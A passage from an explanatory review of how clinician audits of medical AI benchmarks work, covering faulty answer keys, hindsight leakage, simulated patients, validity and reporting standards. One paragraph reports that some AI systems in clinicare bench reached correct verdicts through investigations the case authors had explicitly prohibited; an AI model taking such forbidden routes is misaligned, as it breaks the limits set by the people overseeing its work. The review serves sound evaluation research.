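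Each case also had only one physician, who could have miscalculated. In at least three of the 50 cases, the physician's answer matched neither Gemini's nor the original. The physicians' comments suggest that some questions had no single right answer. Many notes cover weeks or months, but the questions don't specify which day to score. The woman with pneumonia has a CURB-65 score of 2 on arrival, but if her respiratory rate rose to 32 that night, her score would be 3, and both scores would be correct.

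Clinical rules also change. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US federal guidance used a conversion factor of 12 for methadone doses above 60 mg a day. The current guidance uses 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. Some states still publish the older figures.

If the physician's answer was a whole-number score below 20, an answer one point away counted as a match. A wrong score of 3 for the woman with pneumonia would match a physician's 2, even though a score of 3 usually means severe pneumonia. This tolerance applied to both Gemini's answers and the original ones, so it probably raised both percentages.

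### A critique that a physician accepted every time

Before the second phase, one of the three physicians spot-checked Gemini's flags. He picked seven flagged cases from his specialty, read each original answer and Gemini's critique of it, and agreed with all seven critiques.

This perfect agreement and the 74% from the blind review measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence of anchoring. In the spot-check, the physician judged whether the original answer had a real problem, whereas the 74% is the share of cases in which Gemini's own answer was right. The comparable figure from the blind review is 80%, the share of cases (40 of 50) in which the original answer did not match.

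Agreement on seven out of seven flags is compatible with only 80% of Gemini's flags being right, since a physician who judged every flag correctly would then agree with seven in a row about 21% of the time. The physician also chose the seven himself, while the 50 came from a ranking. For both reasons, the comparison can't show whether the visible critique swayed him. A spot-check this small establishes little, since seven agreements leave room for up to 35% of the flags to be wrong.

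### Three kinds of error

Ye and colleagues sorted the errors into three kinds: wrong values taken from the note, wrong scoring rules, and questions that can't be answered from the note.

The impossible albumin level was the patient's hemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, used in place of a missing albumin value. The patient was a 58-year-old man with diabetes and dangerously acidic blood, and the task was to calculate his anion gap, a measure of unexplained acid, corrected for albumin. His sodium, chloride and bicarbonate give an uncorrected gap of 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is very high. The standard correction adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin), which comes to −32.75 with the hemoglobin value, so the reference answer became −2.75. The benchmark would have marked a model wrong for correctly replying that the corrected gap couldn't be computed. A simple check for physiologically possible values would have caught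 this error.

The rule for calculating the Glasgow Coma Scale score involved double counting. A higher total means a more alert patient, so the error made a patient look more alert than the note supported. An error in a program can recur in every case that uses it, so when a physician finds one, all the other cases should be checked.

The third kind includes the sodium correction for high blood sugar, which was requested for a 55-year-old woman with liver masses whose blood glucose was only 33 mg/dL. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such cases and changing the reference answer to "not available", so that the benchmark also tests whether a model recognises a question it shouldn't answer.

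### How wrong reference answers change a score

Let e be the share of cases with a wrong reference answer, a the model's accuracy on the sound cases, and m the rate at which its answers match the wrong reference answers. Then:

measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + em

Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. A model gets 92% of the cases with correct reference answers right and matches 8% of the wrong answers. Its measured accuracy is 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.08, or 71%, which is 21 percentage points below its accuracy on the sound cases. This shortfall equals e(a − m), where e is the share of reference answers that are wrong, a is the model's accuracy on the sound cases, and m is the rate at which it matches wrong answers. If m were greater than a, the errors would raise the model's score.

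In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 cases. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% when graded against the original answers, and the same outputs scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher when graded against the corrected answers. The two answer keys differ substantially in 286 cases (32%). If those cases account for the whole increase, the models matched the corrected answers on them roughly 50 to 71 percentage points more often than they matched the original ones.

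The true underestimate may be smaller. Physicians computed only 50 of the 887 corrected answers, and Gemini supplied nearly all the others. A model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini would get credit for them. The comparison also leaves out the 160 cases on which Gemini's runs gave no consistent answer. These cases are probably harder.

Wrong answers also do damage when developers train models on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases from the benchmark's training set. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching Gemini's recomputed ones, and kept everything else the same. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the 50 cases with physicians' answers. Late in training, the copy trained on recomputed answers averaged 51.9%, and the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4%.

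This test magnifies the difference because the two keys disagreed strongly on its 50 cases. On all 887 cases the difference was 8.7 points, but the grading there relied mostly on Gemini's answers, which favored the copy trained on such answers. On three other medical test sets, including two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the difference was about one point. The published interval for the 13.5-point difference, 10.6 to 16.6, also looks too narrow. It seems to reflect variation between stages of training, but accuracy measured on only 50 cases has a margin of about 14 points either way.

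### ClinicalBench and the meaning of "defective"

Stinard (2026) reports a much higher rate of faulty reference answers in *ClinicalBench*, but also counts smaller faults. The benchmark has 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients, which test whether a model can tell if a disease is present, absent, uncertain, in the past, or only in the patient's family. Software generated the reference answers from the notes, and Stinard, an emergency physician, corrected 54 of them after a pilot review.

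Stinard then reviewed 120 of the questions, each with answers from two systems, and rated the reference answer each time. Of these ratings, 44% were "fully correct". The reported defect rate of 56% includes every lower rating, such as the 19.5% of ratings that called for revision. Stinard rated the reference answer outright wrong 29.5% of the time, which is much closer to the rate in MedCalc-Bench.

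Two outside physicians reviewed a smaller set and found defect rates of 61% to 64%, according to the paper. One was an attending physician with more than 20 years' experience who had a previous relationship with Stinard. The other was a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, who had no previous relationship with him. They rated 100 items, but these were 50 questions with two systems' answers to each, so the rates are based on only 50 different reference answers.

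The figures are also hard to reconcile. According to an appendix, the resident rated only 31 of the 100 references fully correct, which would be a defect rate of 69% by the main review's definition. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.615 for the three physicians' ratings of the reference answers, but says elsewhere that nobody formally measured agreement on these ratings. It seems safe to conclude that all three physicians found something wrong with more than half of the reference answers they saw.

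The sample was also uneven. Questions about absent diseases make up 110 of the 400, but Stinard reviewed only five of them. Weighting each category by its size lowers the 56% only slightly, to 54%, but more than a quarter of that estimate then depends on those five questions.

Most faults followed a pattern. The software often took "history of heart failure" to mean that the heart failure had resolved, whereas doctors usually mean that the patient still has it. It also mistook standard advice, such as calling if a fever develops, for a finding about the patient.

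The questions about medication changes had the worst reference answers. Stinard rated none of these answers fully correct, because the software had confused drugs given in the hospital with drugs prescribed for home. On 15 of these questions, an automatic grader gave Stinard's own record-search system 100%. Stinard reviewed the system's answers without knowing which system had written them, and judged none fully correct and 47% at least partly correct. This gap is partly due to the grader, which looked for keywords and drug names without checking the comparison between the lists. But the example shows that a faulty answer key can also make a system look far better than it is.

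### The hardest questions in four older benchmarks

Faulty reference answers may be concentrated in a benchmark's hardest questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, three based on medical exams or exam preparation and one on research abstracts. They had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, check 612 of the answer keys.

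The auditor saw the question, the answer choices and the key, but not the twelve models' answers. It picked its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined all 136 objections and upheld 125.

| Group of questions | Questions in the group | Audited | Flagged | Flagged as plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model missed them | 107 | 107 | 65 | 18 |
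| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 445 | 60 | 4 |
| Every model solved them | 1,448 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 1,076 | 0 | – | – |

No clinician reviewed the 125 flags, and only 22 of them are claims that the answer key is plainly wrong. Another 37 are claims that a second choice is equally defensible, 63 that the question is ambiguous or flawed, and three that the key is outdated. One question that every model got wrong refers to a picture that isn't in the dataset.

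The audit can't give a fault rate for the four benchmarks because more than a third of the questions could not have been selected. The 60 clean results also don't show that the questions every model solved are sound. Even if the auditor made no mistakes, up to 4.9% of those questions, or about 70, could be faulty. A language model is also poorly suited to detecting a wrong answer key that matches the answers of all twelve other models.

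Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points. Much of that gain would occur even if the answer keys were correct, because removing questions that every model missed raises every score. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 2,671 questions correctly, or 86.83%. Removing only the 65 flagged questions that every model missed would raise its score to 88.7%, and removing the other 60 as well raises it to 89.87%. Removing only the 18 questions that every model missed and the auditor considered plainly wrong would raise its score by half a point.

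Removing the questions hardly changed the order of the models. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had been tied, and Flash moved ahead by 0.3 points. The published percentages imply that Flash had matched the answer key on 19 of the removed questions and Pro on 28. All these matches were among the 60 questions on which the leading models disagreed.

### When errors change the ranking

The same formula explains why. For two models, the measured gap is:

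measured gap = (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(m₁ − m₂)

If both models match wrong reference answers equally often, the better model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks. When 27% of the reference answers are wrong, a 10-point lead on the remaining cases becomes 7.3 points overall, so a study needs more cases to detect it.

The weaker model ranks higher only if it matches enough additional wrong answers to make up for its lower accuracy on sound cases. Suppose again that a quarter of the answers are wrong. The model that gets 92% of the sound cases right and matches 8% of the wrong answers scores 71%. A rival that gets only 86% of the sound cases right but matches 32% of the wrong answers scores 72.5%. The table shows how much higher the rival's match rate on wrong answers must be to offset each percentage point it loses on sound cases.

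| Share of wrong reference answers | Advantage needed per point |
|---|---|
| 4% (all 125 flagged questions, out of 3,076) | 24 points |
| 27% (MedCalc-Bench) | 2.7 points |
| 56% (ClinicalBench, counting every defect) | 0.8 points |

At 4%, only near-ties are at risk, and the only change among the twelve models was that one near-tie was broken. At 27%, the ranking is much less secure. MedCalc-Bench underestimated the four leading models by 16 to 23 points. That variation of about seven points is roughly as large as the spread of the models' original scores, so it could easily have changed their order.

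Models can match the wrong answers in an answer key at different rates for several reasons. A model trained on MedCalc-Bench's original training answers has probably learned some of the mistakes that also appear in the test answers. A model similar to the one that wrote the answer key may make the same mistakes without that training. A more accurate model can also lose points on a case with no albumin level because it detects the omission, while a less accurate one may use the hemoglobin value instead, as GPT-4 did, and be marked correct for answering −2.75.

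A question doesn't affect how models rank if they all miss it or all match its answer key, even when the key is wrong. To check a close ranking between two models, clinicians should review the questions that only one of them got right, including those missed by either model, without knowing which model gave which answer. If a developer submits only the questions its own model missed, corrections can only raise that model's score.

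## What a passed audit does and does not show about a benchmark

Even a perfect audit, in which clinicians review every case and correct every wrong reference answer, shows only that a benchmark's cases and answers are medically correct. If a model then scores 80%, the claim that it can diagnose patients depends on several further premises, and the usual questionnaire covers few of them.

### The premises behind a score

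Psychologists face the same problem because they can't measure depression or intelligence directly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies their vocabulary to medical benchmarks. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outside result, such as a model's accuracy with real patients. Content validity is how well the test covers its field. Construct validity first meant that differences in scores come from differences in the ability itself. Psychologists now mostly use it as the overall term and treat the other kinds as evidence for it.

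On this modern view, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. The same score can support the claim that a model knows which drugs treat pneumonia without supporting the claim that it can treat patients with pneumonia. Alaa and colleagues object to accepting benchmarks on face validity alone, that is, because the questions look right. A clinician audit is stronger evidence because reviewers check the facts, but it does not establish the premises in this table.

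| Premise | A question for clinicians | Other data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The cases represent practice | Which common problems in your clinic are missing from this collection? | Counts of diagnoses and decisions in hospital records |
| The text doesn't give the answer away | Could the first doctor to see this patient have known each of these facts? | Notes written before the diagnosis |
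| The simulator behaves like a patient | Would a patient volunteer this much, this soon? | Answers from real patients |
| The scoring accepts valid alternatives | Which other answers would you accept? | Usually none |
| The cases were not in the training data | None | The training data, or scores on new cases |
| The score predicts performance with real patients | None | The same models' results with real patients |

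### Coverage and format

Reviewers judge cases one at a time, so they may not notice what the whole collection lacks. Alaa and colleagues give the example of the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. A 1982 review found that it captured six of the nine official criteria for depression, covered two only partly and left out agitation. An expert could have approved every question without noticing these gaps.

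Alaa and colleagues looked for similar gaps in MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing questions, by comparing it with notes from a large academic hospital. MedQA has relatively many questions about diagnosis and few about treatment. The hospital notes also mention far more medical concepts per patient, because exam writers include only the details that a question needs. Even if every question is correct, a model rarely has to pick out the important facts from many irrelevant ones.

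*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 333 clinician-written cases in which a model questions a simulated patient and orders tests. The cases cover 304 diagnoses, 278 of which appear only once. That breadth helps to find weak spots, but the same common conditions recur in a real clinic, so average accuracy on these cases is a poor guide to accuracy in everyday practice.

Results also depend on what the model has to do with a case. Fang and colleagues gave some models the full intake information at once, with no conversation, and scored the final diagnosis as before. The published differences imply that GPT-5.4 got 67% right in this format and DeepSeek V4 Pro 64%. When the models had to question the patient, GPT-5.4 rose to 80% and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to 29%. The gap between them grew from 3 points to 51, although the cases and reference answers were the same.

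DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 88% of the required topics with the patient, so poor questioning is not an obvious explanation. It may have had trouble with the software for ordering tests and recording a diagnosis rather than with clinical reasoning, and no review of the cases could determine which.

### The hindsight audit of November 2026

Someone who writes a case from a discharge summary already knows the outcome, and that knowledge can leak into the case. This hindsight leakage may explain why Synthetic Hospital's example patient had his appendix removed before he developed appendicitis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier it is to make a diagnosis from texts written this way.

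The study used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, covering 50 common groups of diagnoses but no injuries or mental disorders. It compared four texts about the same admission for each of 1,053 test patients. Four open models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Phi-4) read one text at a time and ranked the 50 groups, without asking questions or ordering tests. The table shows how often, on average, the models' first choice was right.

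| Text | Contents | Accuracy | Accuracy without diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Presentation-time case | Triage record, allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | A model's summary of the hospital record, without the name of the diagnosis | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Discharge history | The history section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

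The summary raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points over the presentation-time case, and the discharge history by about 20.

Removing the name of the disease hardly changed the differences in accuracy between the four texts. A filter had already rejected 35% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the remaining diagnosis terms from all four texts, accuracy fell by three to five points for each. In a simpler text classifier, many of the most informative words were ordinary descriptions of symptoms, such as "melena", the black stools that can follow bleeding in the gut.

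Zhu and colleagues found this gap after their planned tests of other forms of leakage had failed, so it could have been due to chance. They set a criterion in advance and repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients from the same hospital. The gaps of 11 and 18 points met it. Rewriting the presentation-time case as a narrative added only 1.5 points, so writing style explains little of the difference. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, reducing one model's gap from 15 to 10 points for the summary and from 21 to 7 for the discharge history.

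Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on hindsight. Their presentation-time case lacks the emergency doctor's conversation with the patient about what happened, because MIMIC-IV contains no notes from that moment. For the woman with pneumonia, a triage nurse might have recorded only "short of breath" and her vital signs. The doctor would then have asked about a cough and heard about the yellow sputum, so mentioning the sputum in a summary isn't necessarily hindsight.

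The presentation-time case is also a very weak baseline, since the models did no better with it than with the patient's sex and main complaint alone. Hindsight could account for most of the gap or very little of it, and finding out would require notes written on admission.

### Why such cases pass a questionnaire

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman who arrives with weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. A summary written after her stay describes two days of black, tarry stools, lightheadedness on standing and daily ibuprofen for knee pain.

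A reviewer using the form from the pneumonia example would find nothing wrong with this summary. The findings don't contradict each other, and they support bleeding in the gut better than any other diagnosis. A rationale could cite the stools and the ibuprofen, which are both in the record. The case would pass whether the woman mentioned these details on arrival or the author selected them because they lead to the answer.

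Leakage can even help a case pass an audit. When an author favours details that point to one diagnosis, a reviewer will more readily agree that the findings support it. Blind re-derivation has the same weakness, because the hints that help a model reach the reference answer also help the reviewer.

Reviewers would catch part of the problem if they were asked whether the first doctor could have known each fact. They could then object to a scan result from the third day or an operation after admission. They would still accept the black stools, because the woman could have reported them on arrival. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers write cases from information that staff recorded on arrival, or publish a presentation-time score next to the main one. The second option requires triage records but no reviewers.

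### Simulated test results

Benchmark makers have paid more attention to another possible leak. When a model orders a test that nobody performed, a simulator makes up the result. The simulator has often been given the diagnosis, which the result could then reveal. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise diagnoses from real laboratory results, then applied them to results from five simulators. Giving a simulator the diagnosis made its results easier to classify by at most 1.4 percentage points.

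Overall, the simulated results were less informative than real ones. General-purpose models with a suitable prompt preserved 16% to 62% of the diagnostic information in real results, depending on the model and classifier. DiagGym, a simulator trained on hospital data, preserved over 70%.

Simulated results may still make some cases easier. Zhu and colleagues looked at 175 cases of conditions usually diagnosed with blood and urine tests, such as kidney failure. One model's top five diagnoses included the right one more often with simulated results than with real ones, by 8 percentage points. The analysis was exploratory, but a plausible reason is that when a real patient had a normal result that was unusual for the disease, the simulator replaced it with the typical abnormal one 61% of the time.

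A clinician could easily approve a false test result that a simulator has substituted for the true one. Suppose a woman with pneumonia had a normal white cell count, as some patients do, and the simulator reported a raised one. ClinDEF's reviewers judged whether responses fitted the disease, and by that standard the false raised count looks better than the true normal one.

### Patients who match the record

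Checks of simulated patients often measure whether their replies agree with the record. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations, a patient's reply counts as accurate if it makes a claim that the record covers and contradicts nothing in the record. A simulated patient that recited the entire record in its first reply would get a perfect accuracy score.

Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) complain in *Patients With Personality* that current simulated patients volunteer too much. In their example, a doctor asks what brings the patient in, and the patient reports chest pain "for 3.3 hours", then lists a blood pressure reading, drug doses and a father's fatal heart attack. The patient in their own simulator answers, "My chest hurts!" and gives the rest only in response to questions. A history-taking benchmark that uses the first patient tests reading instead, because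 the patient supplies the details that the doctor should have to ask for.

Clinicians can judge whether a simulated patient reveals more than a real one would if the review form includes a question about it. Chen and colleagues had two physicians read 32 conversations and decide whether a real primary-care patient could plausibly have said each of the patient's turns. The physicians judged 93.8% of the turns plausible. They also judged whether the patient behaved as instructed over each whole conversation, for example by giving vague or incomplete answers. The second question is more useful for detecting oversharing, because when a patient recites its record, each sentence may be plausible on its own.

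Ratings of realism are harder to interpret. Thirty clinicians rated 35 conversations with KlinikeBench's simulated patients and 15 reference conversations adapted from real ones, and gave the simulated conversations higher average marks. Simulated patients can't be more realistic than real ones, so either the adaptation made the reference conversations stilted or the clinicians rewarded something other than realism, such as clear answers.

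Simulated patients can also be convincing individually but too alike as a group. Nearly all of NHS England's synthetic patients, for example, had a penicillin allergy. *PatientSim* (2025) criticised earlier simulations for overlooking how much patients differ, and *The Average Patient* (2026) measures the problem in psychiatry. Seventeen language models filled in symptom questionnaires as patients, and the study compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much. On the standard depression questionnaire, at totals of 15 to 24, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, while only about half of the real respondents did.

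Even people faking symptoms came closer to real patients than the models did. In one data set, 39 uninjured students faked post-injury symptoms to get a reduction in tuition fees. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same totals, while no model exceeded 37%.

This uniformity limits what a benchmark can measure. If every simulated patient with depression sleeps badly, eats badly and can't concentrate, the benchmark can't test whether a model notices that a symptom is absent. The reference answer can also be wrong. Models playing a "mildly" depressed person had a median score of 12, which counts as moderate. In interviews, an assessment model placed only about a quarter of the simulated patients in their stated severity band, compared with about half when the simulator started from a real person's symptom profile.

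*PULSE-CARE* (Dutta, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), an audit of clinical benchmarks with simulated patients, found that scores change substantially when a different simulator plays the patient. Zhu and colleagues cite it as showing that a score holds only for the simulator that produced it. A clinician audit of the written cases would give the same pass rate whichever simulator was used.

Models' scores can change without changing their ranking. Fang and colleagues tested eight models with four patient simulators on 50 of their cases and describe the rankings as relatively stable. But a model that passes 28% of 50 cases could have a true pass rate anywhere from 17% to 42%, so the test is too small to show whether models with similar scores would keep their order.

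### Scoring and training data

Reviewers can help most with the scoring, because they can name other acceptable answers. KlinikeBench did this for diagnoses. But a model passes a case only if it also raises every required topic, stays within the limits on its actions and completes every required step, such as ordering a test or making a referral. Half of the cases have five or more of these steps.

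Claude Opus 5 got 90.7% of the diagnoses right but completed all the required steps in 44.1% of cases and passed only 29.4% outright. Its assessments may have been careless, or some of the steps the benchmark requires may be unnecessary. A second group of clinicians could test this by judging, for each step, whether they would accept a colleague's assessment without it.

An AI system can also reach a correct final answer by a bad route. *clinicare bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue) tested 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases. For some systems, up to one in five correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case authors had explicitly prohibited. A benchmark that scores only the verdict would give these answers full credit.

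No questionnaire can show whether a model was trained on the source of a test case, because the case looks the same to a reviewer either way. If a benchmark maker adapted the case from a published report, the model's training data may already have included that report and its diagnosis. Developers can search their training data for the report, and outsiders can compare the model's scores on old cases with its scores on similar new ones.

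Zhu and colleagues made a rough check of this kind on DiagGym. Its simulated results preserved 70% of the diagnostic information for 225 cases its developers kept out of training and 72% for cases that might have been in it. The similarity is reassuring, but the two sets contained different patients. Benchmarks such as ClinDEF, which generate new cases for each test, avoid direct memorisation but still depend on the other premises.

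### From benchmark cases to real patients

Alaa and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores carry over to hospital data. They matched each MedQA question to ten notes in which a physician named the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. The models they tested are now old, but the method would work just as well with new ones.

| Model | MedQA | Matched hospital cases |
|---|---|---|
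| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% |

All seven models did worse on the hospital cases, and Llama 3 moved from sixth place to first. The correlation between the two columns is practically zero, but with only seven models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which lowers its score for a reason that may have little to do with medical knowledge.

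Alaa and colleagues then looked only at hospital cases that matched questions a model had answered correctly. They conclude that answering a question correctly barely improved a model's chances on the matched cases. That fits GPT-4, which got 29% of these cases right and 28% of all cases, but it fits some other models less well. For Biomerge, at least, a correct exam answer helped predict success on the matched cases. It got 49% of these cases right and 36% of all cases, so it must have got only about 19% right when it had answered the matching question wrongly.

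The fall in accuracy has several possible causes. MedQA questions list the possible answers, which hospital notes don't, and models did worse on MedQA questions with longer lists. Two patients with the same diagnosis can also differ greatly in how hard they are to diagnose. Finally, the comparison treats whatever the physician wrote as correct, so a model can be marked wrong because the physician made a mistake or because the model gave an acceptable alternative.

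A more recent comparison has a similar limitation. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to ask for the information they needed. Most averaged above 50% on cases derived from exam questions, but average accuracy was below 35% on cases from MedCaseReasoning, the collection of published case reports. The paper concludes that exam-style benchmarks systematically inflate results. But journals favour unusual cases, so rarer diseases probably explain part of the gap. A language model had also rewritten the reports, so the comparison isn't simply between artificial and real records.

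A fairer test would pair each generated case with a real case of the same disease and similar difficulty. Researchers could then ask the same question about both, in the same format, and see whether the models' scores and ranking change. Without such pairs, a difference in scores could come from the disease, the format or the writing.

Real records also need a trustworthy reference answer. For *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), panels of specialists reviewed 300 hospital records and agreed on a diagnosis for each. The study also includes the ward doctors' diagnoses, so readers can compare models with routine care as well as with the specialists. Diagnosing from these records still differs from treating patients, because the records contain only the tests that someone else chose to order.

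Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals could test public benchmarks against their own patients and publish only how well the scores carried over, to avoid sharing records. Researchers could then prefer benchmarks that several hospitals had validated.

The final step is to test the system in patient care. One expert, commenting to Science Media Centre España (2026) on new conversational agents for managing disease, called large-scale real-world testing "an absolute necessity" before anyone claims that such systems are useful in practice. The expert also named the use of simulated patients as one of the main limitations of the research.

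### The case for auditing anyway

Clinician audits are still useful. If the answer key requires amoxicillin for a woman with a penicillin allergy, the score on that case is meaningless however realistic the simulator is. A large benchmark can still be useful with a few wrong answers, but any strong claim about medical ability requires correct cases, and checking them takes fewer resources than checking performance on a ward. A failed audit can therefore be enough to reject a benchmark, while a pass removes only one reason for doubt.

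Benchmark makers can also reply that they only want to compare models. If hindsight inflates every model's score by 14 points, the ranking is still right. The audit by Zhu and colleagues partly supports this reply. Six models that could request examinations scored 7 points higher on average with the benchmark-style summary than with the presentation-time case, and only one pair swapped places. But the six ranged in size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and most differed clearly in ability. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the ranking would hold among models of similar strength, which is the choice buyers usually face.

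The reply also depends on a flaw affecting all models about equally. That is plausible for hindsight in the text, since every model is given the same text, but much less plausible for training data, since one developer's model may have been trained on the cases while a rival's was not. The change of format in KlinikeBench also had unequal effects, improving GPT-5.4's performance and greatly worsening DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

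## Standards for running and reporting an audit

Readers can judge a clinician audit only from its published report. No published standard appears to exist for audits of generated case records, but several standards for related work cover parts of such an audit. Most are reporting guidelines, which list the facts a paper should state, so a paper can follow one fully and still describe a poor audit.

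### Standards written for other purposes

*A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 studies in which people judged the output of language models. It draws on these studies to propose a framework called QUEST, which groups 17 dimensions under five principles: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, style of expression, potential for harm, and user trust.

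QUEST defines its dimensions for a model's response, but some would also work for a case record. A reviewer who considers accuracy, reasoning, harm and currency (whether the information is up to date) has several chances to notice amoxicillin in the record of a patient with a penicillin allergy. Empathy and user satisfaction don't apply to an answer key, and no dimension covers whether the findings in a case are enough to reach the diagnosis. Users can choose which dimensions to apply. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026), five experts on bone stress injuries graded models' answers on the seven dimensions that the researchers considered most relevant.

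QUEST's advice on procedure is more useful for a case audit. Tam and colleagues recommend giving evaluators a checklist that defines every answer they can choose, which AI Hospital's form did not provide. They also recommend blinding evaluators and reporting it. According to the journal version of the framework, 41 of the 142 studies reported blinded evaluation, 20 reported unblinded evaluation and 80 gave no information. Blinding in QUEST means hiding whether a person or a model wrote a response. In a case audit, it is more important to hide the reference answer, to prevent anchoring.

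Kottner and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011, before today's language models existed. The 15 items apply to studies of how consistently raters or instruments measure something. Authors should report how they chose the number of raters and cases, what information the raters had, whether they worked independently, and how well they agreed, with a measure of statistical uncertainty. GRRAS fits the part of an audit in which two or more clinicians judge the same cases, but it was not designed to establish whether the judgments they agree on are correct.

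*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the process. Its checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems for papers that develop, adapt or evaluate language models in healthcare. Papers that introduce a medical benchmark usually test models on it, so the guideline applies to them.

The most relevant items concern annotation, the labelling of data. Authors should provide the labelling instructions with examples (item 8a). They should state how many annotators there were, what share of the data more than one of them labelled, and how well they agreed (8b). They should also describe the annotators' background and experience (8c). Item 7d requires similar details about people who make subjective judgments of outcomes.

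Gallifant and colleagues stress that their checklist is not meant for appraising quality. A paper could satisfy item 8b by reporting that a single physician labelled every case. The checklist has no item on whether annotators saw a proposed answer before giving their own. It has an item for the computing time a study used, but none for the time reviewers spent. A panel is due to consider changes to the guideline every three months, so authors should cite the version they used.

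CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (2026), which tested advice to parents about vitamin D deficiency, CHART emphasises complete reporting of model identifiers, prompts, reference standards, archived responses and potentially harmful responses. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, a tutorial on using language models to compare clinical guidelines, used the CHART checklist outside its intended field and marked the items that did not fit as partial or not applicable. Benchmark makers could do the same, but they would still have to add the details of their case audit.

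In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of AI-enabled medical devices to explain how clinicians set their reference answers. The explanation should cover the protocol the clinicians followed, how the makers collected and reconciled their evaluations, and how much the clinicians varied, both from one another and when they repeated a judgment. The guidance concerns evidence submitted to market a device, so it does not bind the makers of a research benchmark. Variation is still worth reporting for a benchmark, since a reference answer that clinicians often dispute is a weak basis for grading a model.

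### A checklist for medical benchmarks

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a standard for case audits. Its checklist, MedCheck, has 46 criteria for medical benchmarks, each worth up to two points. One criterion directly covers generated data, and to get full marks on it, benchmark makers have to describe in detail how they generated the data and how they verified it, for example through expert review. Separate criteria cover medical experts' review of the dataset and the verification of reference answers.

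A benchmark earns marks on all three criteria by describing its process well. None of them sets a minimum sample size, a pass rate or a level of agreement, so a benchmark could get full marks even if a quarter of its reference answers were wrong.

Chen, Yu and colleagues applied MedCheck to 56 benchmarks, including AI Hospital, and found no clear data audit or expert review in 31 (55%). Because they used only public material and scored missing information as zero, some of the 31 may have had an unreported audit. They also found that 45 benchmarks had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public feedback channel through which a clinician could report a wrong reference answer.

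The scoring has the same weakness as many case audits. GPT-4o proposed a score and an explanation for each criterion, and a language-processing researcher checked them. Chen, Yu and colleagues defend this method, arguing that people who search long documents unaided often miss relevant passages. That is a good reason to show the researcher the passages, but not the proposed score. Deciding whether a description is complete enough for two points instead of one takes judgment, and seeing a proposed score can anchor that judgment. Three researchers scored the same five benchmarks, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, but each of the other benchmarks was scored by only one of them.

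It is also unclear whether a high MedCheck score means a better benchmark. Chen, Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between a benchmark's MedCheck score and how closely models' results on it followed their results on held-out material from the medical journal *JAMA*, and they describe the higher-scoring benchmarks as significantly more effective. But the published p-value is 0.144, which is not statistically significant, and a correlation that high gives such a p-value only with three data points.

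### Doctorina MedBench

*Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of these standards because it reports the gaps in its audit unusually openly. Physicians wrote the benchmark's synthetic cases, and a language model plays the patient in each one. The paper compares Doctorina, a medical AI system made by the authors' own company, with GPT-5, which was given a one-sentence instruction, on 254 cases.

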